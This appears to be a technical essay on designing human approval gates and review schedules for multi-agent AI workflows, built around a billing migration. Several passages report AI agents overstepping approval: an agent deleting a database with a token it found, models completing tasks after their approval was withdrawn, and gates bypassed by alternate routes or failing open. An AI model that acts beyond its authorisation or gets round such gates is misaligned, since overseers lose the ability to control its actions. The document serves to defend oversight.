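The firm should delete the old records last, preferably well after everything else. Deleting them does not directly harm any customer, but the old contracts show who is owed a refund and how much. A customer on a yearly plan could mistake the first charge of 240 dollars for the annual renewal and notice the error only when a second charge arrives a month later, so the firm should keep the records at least until then.

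## Placing approval before actions that cannot be undone

In the billing job, a person should approve the emails, the card charges and the deletion of the old records before they happen, because these steps are the hardest to undo. An approval gate protects such a step only if the agents have no way around it, so the firm has to consider every route a run could take to the action, including unexpected ones.

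### Covering every route

The possible steps of a run form a graph, with arrows showing which steps may follow which. A gate dominates an action if every path from the start of the run to that action passes through the gate. If deleting the gate from the graph leaves no path from the start to the action, the gate dominates the action.

Suppose the firm puts a single gate before the switch-over to the new service. The main route to charging cards is then

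price table → test copy → gate → switch-over → emails → card charge.

But some customers sign up while the migration is under way. They have no old records to copy, so the orchestrator sends them straight to the billing agent:

price table → late sign-up → card charge.

With the gate deleted, the late sign-ups still lead to a charge. The gate therefore dominates the switch-over but not the charges.

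The firm could add a gate directly before the card charge, where the routes meet, which would dominate the charge. Or it could keep the existing gate and add another on the late sign-up route. Neither gate dominates the charge alone, but together they form a cut, meaning a set of gates whose removal leaves no path to the action. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses cuts where different branches need different kinds of approval. Here, the approver on the main route has to compare the new prices with old contracts, while the approver for late sign-ups, who have no old contract, needs the price each customer was quoted when they joined.

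*Agentproof*, a tool described by Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), automates the deletion test. It extracts the graph from four common agent frameworks, removes the human steps and searches for sensitive tools that a run can still reach. It returns the offending path, and its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps. The tool also has a weaker check for whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. The firm's original design would pass that check even though late sign-ups bypass the gate. In a benchmark of 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote themselves, ten had no human step, though some of those were low-risk jobs that arguably didn't need one. For the LangGraph framework, the tool identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would miss a gate called "manager review".

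Dominance guarantees that a run reaches the gate before the charge, but not that a rejection stops the run. Only the arrow for "approved" should lead to the charge, because the gate would still dominate the charge if the arrow for "rejected" eventually led there too.

The graph may also be incomplete, because agents choose their steps during the run. Xavier and colleagues would check the graph again whenever it changes. Putting the gate at the tool is simpler. A card charge has to go through the payment service whatever steps the agents choose, so a gate directly in front of that service dominates the charge, and no one has to map the earlier steps.

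### Keeping the credential away from the agents

An approval check in front of the payment service works only if there is no other way to reach the service. An agent that holds the payment credential can make a charge at any step without approval. The token that the PocketOS agent found let it delete the database in the same way. The component that checks approval should therefore hold the credential, and the agent should only be able to ask that component to act.

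Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that the person who approved a code change normally merged it under their own login, so approval and the power to act stayed together without much deliberate effort. Now an agent may hold the login while the person reads the change on another screen. They note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands that can access the user's own credentials. The firm can separate the agents from the credentials by issuing a short-lived token for a single action to the checking component, by blocking the agents' network access to the service, or by running the agents in a sandbox that contains no credentials.

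*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) tested this separation by assuming that an attacker had complete control of the agent proposing the actions. Its system rechecks the exact approved request at the component holding the credential. It blocked all 44 attacks and admitted all 44 matching legitimate requests. However, requiring an exact match with a list approved in advance lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. In a separate test, a looser form of approval let nine or ten more ordinary tasks finish, with no unsafe effects observed. The guarantee depends on the operator listing every credential, process and network path that can produce the effect. The prototype checks the system against that list but does not find routes missing from it.

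### When the approved work changes

Suppose the firm now has a gate in front of the payment service and no agent holds the credential. At ten, someone checks the price table against the old contracts, corrects the faulty entry and approves the table for billing. At eleven, the orchestrator asks the mapping agent to add a missing plan. The agent regenerates the whole table from its own notes, which restores the faulty price of 240 dollars a month, and the billing agent charges the customers. The run passed through the gate with a person's approval, but nobody had approved the regenerated prices.

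Such failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had not shown. In the other five, an approval still applied after a later change. For example, a user approved running a script, something rewrote the script, and the new version ran under the old approval.

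The guarded-commit design of Bindschaedler and colleagues makes the approval part of the data that the system checks before it acts. Each decision goes into a ledger that allows additions but no alterations, together with the evidence the approver saw. A component called the commit adapter holds the credential and performs the action only if four conditions hold:

1. The approval covers the path taken. The surrounding software, never the language model, supplies a record of the steps that the run took. That path must exist in the plan that the system checked beforehand, and it must contain the kind of approval that the plan requires for it. An approval for the migrated customers does not cover a late sign-up.
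2. The policy version is the same. When the transaction begins, the system fixes the version of the firm's approval rules and the part of the ledger that counts. A decision made under an older rule, which perhaps required only one approver, cannot authorise a transaction that began under a newer one.
3. The artefact is identical. The ledger stores a hash of the approved file, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a single price changes the hash. If the approver edits the file, the ledger stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
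4. Any reuse of an earlier decision is valid. The policy version and the relevant context must match, and the earlier approver's authority must still be good. The system then writes a new record that points back to the original decision. A rule may also replace the person if the policy permits it and the rule's own checks pass.

The third condition would have stopped the charges from the regenerated table. If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action and the system checks the plan again or asks for a new decision.

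### What the tests of guarded commits show

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the coverage check on 999 artificial plans, and it made no mistakes. Some plans were sound, while others had a missing gate, a gate of the wrong kind or a gate on only some routes. They describe this as a unit test of the algorithm. None of the plans contained loops, which the system would have to unroll before running the check.

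They also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 traces of past human reviews. The reconstructed hash matched the recorded one in every trace that included the reviewed work. They used the same traces to test the fourth condition, checking how many reviews the system could have skipped by reusing an earlier decision and how often the reused decision would have differed from the person's real one.

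| Reviewed work | Traces | Reviews skipped | Decisions that differed, as a share of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reuse was nearly useless for code and unreliable for writing, where about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the person's own. One likely reason is that the matching rule for writing compared the preceding text and the prompt but left out the suggestion itself. The rule for translations likewise left out the translated draft. A firm that reuses approvals should include what the person judged in its matching rule.

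An automatic rule did worse. It let short, low-risk translations skip review if they passed checks on terminology and structure, and people had changed about 63% of the additional translations it let through.

Nobody has compared guarded commits with an ordinary approval process in a working system. The traces also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so that part of the test used invented data. The results show that a system can build and check such records, but not how many wrong actions the checks would prevent. The design also doesn't check whether the approver was right, so if someone approves the wrong price table, the adapter will protect the wrong prices.

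### An early gate or a late one

Mistakes are easier to correct at an early approval gate because the agents have done little work that depends on them. At a late gate the approver can know more, but rejecting the work wastes more of it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises putting the checkpoint where intervention can still change the outcome. If a plan grows beyond the request unnoticed, correcting it after the work is finished takes much more effort, and a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only document what happened.

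A simple calculation shows how the two considerations trade off. Suppose the work contains an error. Let d be the chance that the gate catches it, c the cost of correcting it at that point, and H the harm if the action goes ahead. The expected cost is

d × c + (1 − d) × H.

In an invented example, an approval gate on the price table catches 70% of errors, and a correction there costs 10 dollars. A gate just before the emails and charges catches 80%, but a correction costs 500 dollars because the agents must redo the migration. If wrong charges would do 50,000 dollars of harm, the expected cost of an error is 15,007 dollars with the early gate and 10,400 dollars with the late one. In this example, the late gate is better whenever the harm exceeds about 3,930 dollars. The harm from an irreversible error is usually large, so even a small improvement in detection justifies redoing a lot of work.

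However, the reviewer at the late gate needs to see new evidence. In the billing job this is possible because the billing agent has by then prepared the charges, which include 400 customers on yearly plans, all due to pay on the same day. If their renewals were spread evenly over the year, only about 33 would fall due in any month. A reviewer could not see this from the price table alone.

Using both gates would reduce the expected cost to about 3,127 dollars if the late gate caught 80% of whatever the early one missed. That rate is optimistic if the same person reads the same summary at both gates. The firm should place the late gate after the notice agent has drafted the emails but before it sends any, since the emails go out before the charges.

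An early approval also has longer to go out of date before anyone uses it.

### Act, notify or ask

People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them, so a common solution is to sort actions into three tiers. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts them by impact and reversibility. Agents carry out low-risk, reversible actions on their own. Medium-risk actions go ahead while the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers.

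For the billing job, this might give:

| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the old contracts | Act | Changes nothing |
| Write the price table | Act | The firm can restore an old version before anyone outside uses the prices |
| Refund one customer | Notify | Small amount, and a person can correct it later |
| Switch the firm to the new service | Ask | Affects all 2,000 customers, and gets harder to reverse with each new sign-up |
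| Email all customers | Ask | Cannot be taken back |
| Charge the cards | Ask | The firm can refund the money, but the impact is large |
| Delete the old records | Ask | Irreversible without a tested backup |

An agent can draft the price table without waiting for permission, but someone should still read the draft.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use a different set of outcomes, in which rules first deny some actions, then allow others, and a person decides the rest. The outright ban is a useful addition because a tired approver cannot let a banned action through. The firm might, for example, forbid agents from ever deleting backups.

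The boundaries between tiers are a matter of policy. A companion document, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. It recommends that one person approve even low-risk changes, so that agents act alone only on read-only tasks. Neither document reports measurements that would show which policy is better. The security guidance also warns against letting a language model that reads untrusted material decide an action's tier. The material could cause the model to classify a dangerous action as harmless, so fixed rules should determine the final tier.

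Standing approvals can reduce the number of requests by letting a person approve a type of action once, after which later actions of that type go ahead. AWS would limit each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and make it revocable. For instance, the firm could let the billing agent retry a declined card once at the same amount, but should not approve all future payments in advance.

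### Pausing for an answer

An approval may take days, so the system has to stop without losing its progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how LangGraph does this. When a run reaches a step marked for human input, the framework saves the state to permanent storage and stops. After a person reads the state and responds, the framework loads the saved state, adds the response and continues.

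When AWS's workflow service, Step Functions, pauses a workflow, it sends a token to an approval application. A person makes the decision there, and the application returns the token with a success or failure message that determines how the workflow continues. Bedrock Agents, another AWS product, can show the user the proposed function and its parameters and ask for a yes or no. It can also pass the whole call to the surrounding application, which may change, check or refuse it.

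With several agents, the firm must also decide what else should stop while one action awaits approval. If the other agents carry on, they may build on work that is later rejected, but if everything stops, a single doubtful price can hold up the whole migration. Jarmak recommends specifying which later actions agents may not take during the pause. While the charges await approval, the notice agent should not send emails quoting the same prices, but the migration agent can go on checking addresses.

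Gates can also fail open, meaning that a fault in the gate lets actions through. Jarmak describes this happening in two of their own systems. Missing components let scripts bypass an approval queue, and a check meant to block code changes stopped blocking them when a program it needed was absent. The remedy is to test the gate in a safe copy of the system by breaking each part the gate depends on, and then to try a rejection, an expired approval and every alternative route. The test passes only if the action never runs.

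### When nobody answers

An approval request without a time limit can hold up a run indefinitely. AWS recommends sending an overdue request to another approver or a manager. If there is still no answer, it recommends falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. A firm should not count silence as consent, because the busier an approver was, the more actions would go ahead without review.

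Blocking an action until someone approves it is not always the safe choice. If the billing agent gets no reply, postponing the charges for a day does little harm. But if a security agent asks to disable a stolen login and no one replies, the thief keeps access. The firm should choose what happens by default when no one replies by comparing, for each action, the harm of a wrong action with the harm of delay. Where delay could be worse, Jarmak would allow an emergency bypass with a required follow-up and a record of who used it, why, its scope and the evidence available.

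### When the world changes during the wait

If a person approves a charge on Monday and the customer cancels on Tuesday, an agent that resumes from its saved state on Wednesday still has Monday's information. The four conditions of the guarded commit may not catch the cancellation, because they compare the action with the approval, not with the current state of the world. They also apply the policy version fixed at the start, so a rule the firm tightens midway does not stop the action.

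Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals expire in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. They took approvals that were correct when given and checked them again eight control steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer valid, depending on the system. They then estimated how long each approval would last:

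lifetime in steps = distance from the safety limit / recent change per step.

For example, if a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, currently loses 4%, and has recently been changing by one percentage point per step, an approval should last about six steps. If the approval is used after eight steps, it is too old, and the system falls back to a safe action. This method reduced the expiry rates to between 0% and 1.8%, perhaps partly because it let fewer actions through. A fixed rule issued the approvals and no people took part, so the percentages don't carry over to an office. A firm could still apply the principle roughly by making approvals expire sooner where the facts change quickly.

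A more direct method is to check again just before acting, but the system needs to know what to check. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several checks on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. Before each action, they made a change that was either dangerous, such as withdrawing permission, or harmless, such as updating an audit note. They also tried five dangers missing from the stated conditions.

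| Check at the moment of action | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe actions, as a share of all attempts | Unstated dangers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 45.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Do the stated conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The share of unsafe actions is high because the researchers deliberately timed the changes for the worst moment. Checking the stated conditions allowed the most useful work, but it missed everything nobody had thought to state, including an expired approval. The choice of check should therefore depend on how often the action occurs. For thousands of routine updates, blocking 80% of harmless changes would be intolerable. The firm will delete its old records only once, so it can use both checks and accept that a false alarm would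 require a second look.

The system, not the agent, should record which version the person approved. When Zheng and colleagues relied on version numbers written by small open models, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action, because a model sometimes wrote a number that happened to match the changed record.

Stronger agents cannot be trusted to notice when an approval or its conditions change either. Santos-Grueiro gave agents tasks that they were permitted to complete only while an approval and its conditions still held, then changed the approval or a condition partway through. The table shows how often they completed the task anyway. The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs that its provider refused.

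| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The first column is partly unfair to the models, since in 22 of the 36 cases they had no tool that could have revealed the change. The last column is more informative, because both Claude models could have asked whether the approval still held and often didn't. A notice worked well, but someone has to send it in time. When the receiving service checked the approval itself, no unauthorised action went through.

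Common frameworks often don't check whether an approval still holds before acting on it. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval features of LangChain and OpenHands do not reread the approval policy or the outside state before running an approved action. The OpenAI Agents SDK ties an approval to a particular call and its arguments, which protects against changes to the request but not against changes in the outside state.

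The check also has to confirm that the same approval is both valid and for the current version. Suppose the price table is now at version 8, whose approval has been withdrawn, while an approval for version 7 is still valid. If the system checks separately for a valid approval and for an approval that names the current version, both checks will pass even though nobody currently approves version 8.

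When a lost reply leaves it unclear whether an approved payment went through, Tong and colleagues keep the approval reserved until they know the outcome. They allow a replacement only after confirming that the original had no effect and can no longer have one. In 80 tests with retries, race conditions and crashes, no payment or message was sent twice.

### Harm that builds up from reversible actions

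One objection to this approach is that it protects against single large mistakes while small ones accumulate. Suppose the firm lets a service agent give any customer a credit of up to 20 dollars without asking. The firm can reverse each credit, so none needs approval. But if the agent gives the full amount to all 2,000 customers, the credits total 40,000 dollars, and many customers will have spent the money before anyone notices. Huang and Zhou recognise that actions can be safe individually but dangerous together, and propose nested limits, such as caps on spending and on the rate of requests.

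The objection is correct, but it calls for an additional gate and does not weaken the case for the existing ones. Let U be the total cost of undoing everything the agents have done since the last approval, and u the cost of undoing the next action. The system asks a person when

U + u > B,

where B is a budget that the firm has set. With a budget of 500 dollars, the agent could give 25 credits before it had to ask. All the agents must draw on the same budget, and the component that makes the change must check and reduce it in one operation, as *Matoi* (2026) requires. Otherwise two agents could each see 20 dollars left and both spend it.

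A budget works for money and numbers of records, but some harm has no obvious unit of measurement. An agent that reads 500 contracts changes nothing, yet it may collect enough personal information in one file to make a later leak serious. Jarmak suggests using another agent to check whole sequences of actions for steps that are each permitted but together defeat a control, though the suggestion rests on one practitioner's account and is not supported by measurements.

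A wrong assumption is even harder to catch with a budget. The faulty price is easy to undo while the agents are copying it from file to file, and no limit on spending or deletion would prompt anyone to check it. Requiring approval before the emails go out gives the firm one chance to find the error, but only after every agent has used it in its work.

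## When to review work that can still be redone

The firm can discard a faulty price table, test copy or draft email and have the agents redo it, so none of these needs the gates used for irreversible actions. Frequent reviews use up a person's attention, but if a review comes late, the agents may already have spent hours building on a mistake.

### A square-root rule for the interval

Suppose a person reviews the work every T minutes and each review takes C minutes. Errors arise at a rate of λ per minute, and each error spoils all the work in its interval. For every minute of work, reviews then cost C/T minutes and errors cost λT minutes, so the total is

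C/T + λT.

Longer intervals make reviews cheaper and errors more expensive. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, −C/T² + λ = 0, which gives

T = √(C/λ).

If a review takes four minutes and one error occurs per 200 minutes of work, the best interval between reviews is T = √(4 × 200) ≈ 28 minutes. Reviewing and redoing spoiled work then add about 17 minutes to each hour of work, half for each.

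If five agents build on the same faulty state and errors come from a single source, each error wastes five times as much work, and the best interval falls to √(C/5λ) ≈ 13 minutes. If each of the five agents makes errors at the original rate, and every error spoils everyone's work, the loss is 25 times the original and the interval falls below six minutes.

Engineers who run long computations have a similar rule for how often to save a snapshot. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) traces it to a first-order approximation by Young, which Daly refined to include recovery time. A crash happens on average halfway between two snapshots, so it destroys only T/2 of work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that the best interval balances this loss against the time spent saving. That interval is √(2C/λ), or 40 minutes in the example.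 A firm should use the shorter interval if it responds to an error by restoring the last reviewed snapshot and discarding everything since. The longer one fits if the reviewer can quickly find the faulty step and keep the work before it.

The rule works well even with poor estimates. Reviewing twice or half as often as the optimum raises the total cost by only 25%. Because the interval depends on the square root of the error rate, a firm can misjudge that rate by a factor of four without raising the total cost by more than 25%.

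Its assumptions can matter more:

- A minute of the reviewer's time is worth the same as a minute of an agent's work. If it is worth ten times as much, C is effectively 40 and the interval grows to 89 minutes.
- Every review catches every error. If a review catches only half, an error survives for two intervals on average, and the best interval falls to 20 minutes. This works only if each review has a fresh chance of catching the error. A reviewer who finds 240 dollars a month plausible at ten o'clock will probably find it plausible at half past.
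- Errors arise at a constant rate, and rarely enough that two seldom fall in the same interval.
- A review takes equally long however much work has built up, and correcting an error takes no time.

*Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) raises a related doubt about whether the formula remains accurate for software that creates its tasks as it runs, where saving times and intervals vary. The same doubt applies to agents that choose their own steps, so the 28 minutes should be treated as a rough guide.

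### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

A more detailed model comes from Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, who began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks each. Seven of the eight disliked reviewing the work only at the end. Most of the 40 trials followed the same cycle:

1. Confirm. The person checks whether the latest result looks right.
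2. Diagnose. If it does not, the person inspects the steps in order to find the earliest mistake.
3. Correct. The person tells the agent what went wrong.
4. Redo. The agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

The model chooses review points that minimise the expected time for this cycle. Suppose a person has confirmed the work up to step i, and the next review comes after step j. Let pₘ be the chance that the agent gets step m right, given that the earlier steps are right. The chance that the whole interval is right is

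P = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pⱼ,

and the chance that the first error is at step m is

qₘ = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ).

Let V(i) be the expected remaining time from step i under the best schedule, with V = 0 once a person has confirmed the last step. The expected time if the next review comes after step j is then

E(i, j) = confirmⱼ + P × V(j) + Σₘ qₘ × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correctₘ + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)],

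where m runs from i + 1 to j. The term V(m − 1) appears because, after the redo, only the steps before m count as confirmed. The best next review is the j that gives the lowest E(i, j), and this lowest value is V(i). A program can solve the equation by starting with the last step and working backwards.

In the paper's example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming the work, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out the time for correcting, since every error needs correcting under any schedule. If only the last step remains,

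V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)),

so V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.53. With two steps left, a review after each takes 3.06 units on average and a single review at the end takes 2.39, so the person should skip the review in between. Continuing back to the start gives these totals, which leave out the first run of the five steps:

| Reviews | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 |
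| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 |

The extra review comes straight after the two least reliable steps. If it finds that step 2 was wrong, the schedule changes, and the next review comes after step 3.

The square-root rule assumes that an error loses the whole interval, and the example also makes this assumption look less crude. The earlier an error falls in the interval, the quicker it is to find but the more steps it leaves to redo. Here the two effects cancel exactly, so finding an error and redoing the steps takes the same total time wherever the error falls. The assumption is therefore reasonable when inspecting a step takes about as long as redoing it.

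The best number of reviews depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated image-editing job with 16 steps, the best schedule had a review after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. The number of reviews fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% one review at the end was enough.

### The study with 48 participants

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single review at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The agents had 8 to 16 steps and a fixed success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step.

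With the model's schedule, participants took 228.86 seconds per task instead of 264.70, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for the game and 7.46% for image editing. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate reviews, while seven preferred a single review at the end. Each intermediate review took 38% less time on average because there were fewer steps to consider.

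Intermediate reviews cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Since agents' errors tend to begin early in a run, these results favour intermediate reviews.

However, the paired trials behind these figures were all set up to include an error. When a run has no errors, extra reviews only add time. The study's success rates imply that about a third of runs would be error-free, and many of today's agents do better than that on tasks of this length, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

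The tasks also had clear right and wrong answers and involved one agent at a time. The model assumes that people find every error, but they missed one in 5 of the 40 earlier trials, twice because it was unclear whether a hotel choice was wrong. Participants did not try any other intermediate schedule. Zhou and colleagues simulated some, with reviews at random steps, and the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these. When all steps are equally reliable, the number of reviews seems to matter more than their exact positions.

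### Reviewing more often near the start

A person who has time for only a few reviews has another reason to do them early. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) consider a fixed number of reviews in which the person rereads the whole draft each time, so later reviews take longer. Under their assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work proceeds. If rereading takes almost no time, the gaps should be nearly equal, and if the time rises steeply as the draft grows, all the reviews should come at the very start.

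The experiment tested several review schedules on ten web pages, each built in ten sections. Language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. The reading load is the number of sections the reviewer had to read, added up over all reviews.

| Reviews after sections | Quality, from 1 to 10 | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 7.74 | 10 |
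| 1, 4 and 9 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 6.58 | 24 |

Evenly spaced reviews required 50% more reading than the best schedule, and the difference in quality was within the margin of error. In a second test, on literature reviews for 40 research papers, the five schedules with reviews scored almost the same, between 4.86 and 5.06, and differed mainly in how much the reviewer had to read. The argument for the best schedule is weaker if the reviewer reads only what is new since the last review, as in the model of Zhou and colleagues.

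### When unreviewed errors feed each other

A firm can also ask what share of actions to leave unreviewed. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model. Let a be the share of actions without review, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from an isolated unreviewed action. For reversible work, this harm is mainly the cost of redoing it. The number β measures how strongly unreviewed errors make each other worse. The expected cost per action is

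c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

If β = 0, the best policy is all or nothing: review every action if h is greater than c, and none if it is smaller. If β is positive and h is smaller than c, the best unreviewed share is

a* = (c − h) / (2βh),

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. The table shows how this share falls as β rises.

| β | Harm is 0.3 of the review cost | Harm is 0.8 of the review cost |
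|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 8% |
| 3 | 39% | 4% |

A firm that judges each action in isolation would review nothing in either column, because each review costs more than the harm it prevents. When one error can cause others, a review also protects the later work that would have used the faulty result.

Darapaneni and colleagues present the model as conceptual, and nobody has estimated its parameters for a working system. The model also treats all actions as interchangeable. A supervisor who reviews a fifth of the actions should start with those whose results many other steps depend on, rather than choosing at random.

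### Corrections that arrive late

Agents can keep working while someone reviews reversible work. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) let later steps run while automated checkers examined earlier ones, and rolled the later steps back if a check changed the result substantially. This cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49% on three sets of tasks. However, a correction may reach agents after their work has already changed.

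Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, shows mathematically that such corrections can do harm. In the simplest case, let xₜ be the error in one agent's estimate in round t. A corrector pushes the estimate back by a share β of the error from δ rounds earlier (this β has nothing to do with the one above):

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − βxₜ₋δ.

Suppose an estimate has been 100 dollars too high for two rounds, and corrections are one round late. The error then develops like this:

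| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −25 | −25 | −12.5 |
| β = 1.2 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 |

The weaker correction overshoots a little and then settles, while the stronger one keeps responding to an error that has already changed, so its swings grow. For this single estimate to settle, β must stay below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), where δ is the delay in rounds. The limit is 1 at a delay of one round, about 0.62 at two and about 0.28 at five.

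In a network, the agents also move towards their neighbours' estimates. If eₜ lists the errors of all the agents that are not correctors, Itkin's equation is

eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηL)eₜ − ηκeₜ₋δ + ηg.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the errors as they are, and L is a matrix that describes the links between the agents. The number η is the size of each adjustment, κ is the strength of the correction, and g is a constant push from faulty agents. At a delay of one round, the network settles exactly when

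ηκ < 1 and μ < 2/η + κ,

where μ is the largest eigenvalue of L. The product ηκ plays the role of β above, and the other condition prevents agents from overreacting to their neighbours. Unlike the contagion threshold, which concerns how readily an error spreads, these limits concern the effect of correcting it. Even a network that settles will generally settle on a wrong value if faulty agents keep pushing it.

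Something similar could happen in the billing job. A reviewer sees a yearly price of 240 dollars listed as monthly and tells the mapping agent to divide it by twelve. If the agent has already corrected the entry to 20 dollars a month, the late instruction reduces it to 1.67 dollars. An instruction to set the price at 240 dollars a year would do no damage if it arrived late. Reviewers should therefore state the correct value where they can, instead of the change to make.

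### Placing a few correctors

Itkin also asks where to put a limited number of correctors, meaning agents or people with access to verified evidence. The proposed greedy rule tries a corrector at every position, keeps the one that most lowers coherence, and repeats until no correctors are left. Coherence here measures how far the network drifts from the truth when random disturbances hit its agents. The rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction, because each new corrector helps less than it would have if added earlier.

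In an example with eight correctors and three tightly connected groups of five agents, the greedy rule lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement reached 2.5 on average, and choosing the agents with the most links did worst, at 2.9. For an overseer, this suggests spreading a few reviewers across the groups instead of concentrating them on the best-connected agents. However, the guarantee covers only this measure, and Itkin gives a six-agent network in which the placement with better coherence has a larger expected squared error.

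A companion paper, *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026), considers whether to buy a few strong correctors or many medium ones. The answer depends on how quickly quality rises with cost. In tests of one model family, extra size brought diminishing returns for checking facts and mathematics, which favours many medium correctors, but increasing returns for tracing what code does.

Tests on language models have not settled whether late corrections cause oscillation in practice. In one experiment, ordinary software calculated a delayed correction and the agents followed it. In five of six models, the agents' errors varied more at the longer delay, but this mainly shows that agents can pass on an unstable correction that someone else designed. In the other experiment, a model checked agents' factual answers on 400 questions, either at once or five rounds late. The agents declined to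 answer so often that the delay could have made errors either more or less variable. The stability limits are therefore a reason to be careful with late corrections, but a firm should not use them as settings for a real system.

### Which coordination points to review first

Ro and colleagues provide more direct evidence about where errors matter most. They planted faults in more than 100 workflows by changing a step's instructions, removing its context or replacing its output, then measured how far the final accuracy fell. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most, and those in the middle did the least. Faults also did more damage in steps that combined many inputs. With the same budget, prioritizing checks in this order gave higher accuracy than spacing them evenly or placing them at random.

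Ro and colleagues found that the number of later steps that used a result made hardly any difference to final accuracy. This is compatible with the advice to review sooner when five agents share the same state, because that advice is about avoiding extra work. Later steps may correct an error before it affects the final answer, but the correction still takes effort, as does any work based on the error. The ranking may also differ for human reviewers, since the study used automated checkers and mostly small models on tasks with known answers.

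Taken together, the evidence supports starting with these coordination points:

- The task brief. It takes only a minute or two to read, and all the work depends on it. The reviewer should read the version that the orchestrator passes to its workers, because that is where a clear request can become garbled.
- The division of the goal. A person can see from a short list whether any part lacks an agent, which the workers are unlikely to notice.
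- The merging of results. This step combines the most inputs, and it is usually the last chance to compare the parts with each other before they reach an approval gate.

Handoffs come next. Those that deserve attention are quick to read and supply several agents. The price table is the best example in the billing job, because a person can compare a short table with a few old contracts and no other agent has used it yet. The cost of correcting the wrong price rises with every later stage:

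| Time of review | What the person reads | What the agents must redo |
|---|---|---|
| After the price table | One row per plan, beside old contracts | One entry |
| After the test copy | A sample of 2,000 records | The entry and 400 records |
| After the emails and charges are ready | Draft emails and the list of charges | The entry, 400 records, 400 emails and 400 charges |

The firm still needs the gate before the emails and charges, but the early review can pay for itself in saved work alone. With the figures from the earlier invented example (70% of errors caught early at 10 dollars each, 80% caught late at 500 dollars each), adding the early review saves, for every error in the table, an average of

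0.7 × (0.8 × 500 − 10) = 273 dollars

of rework, before counting any harm from wrong charges. If the review itself costs 10 dollars, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error in the table is above about 4%. With old records as untidy as this firm's, the chance is probably higher than that.

The square-root rule is still useful as an upper limit on how long the agents work without review. If the mapping agent has not finished the table after half an hour, a person can check the rows it has already written.

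## What a reviewer must see to judge a step

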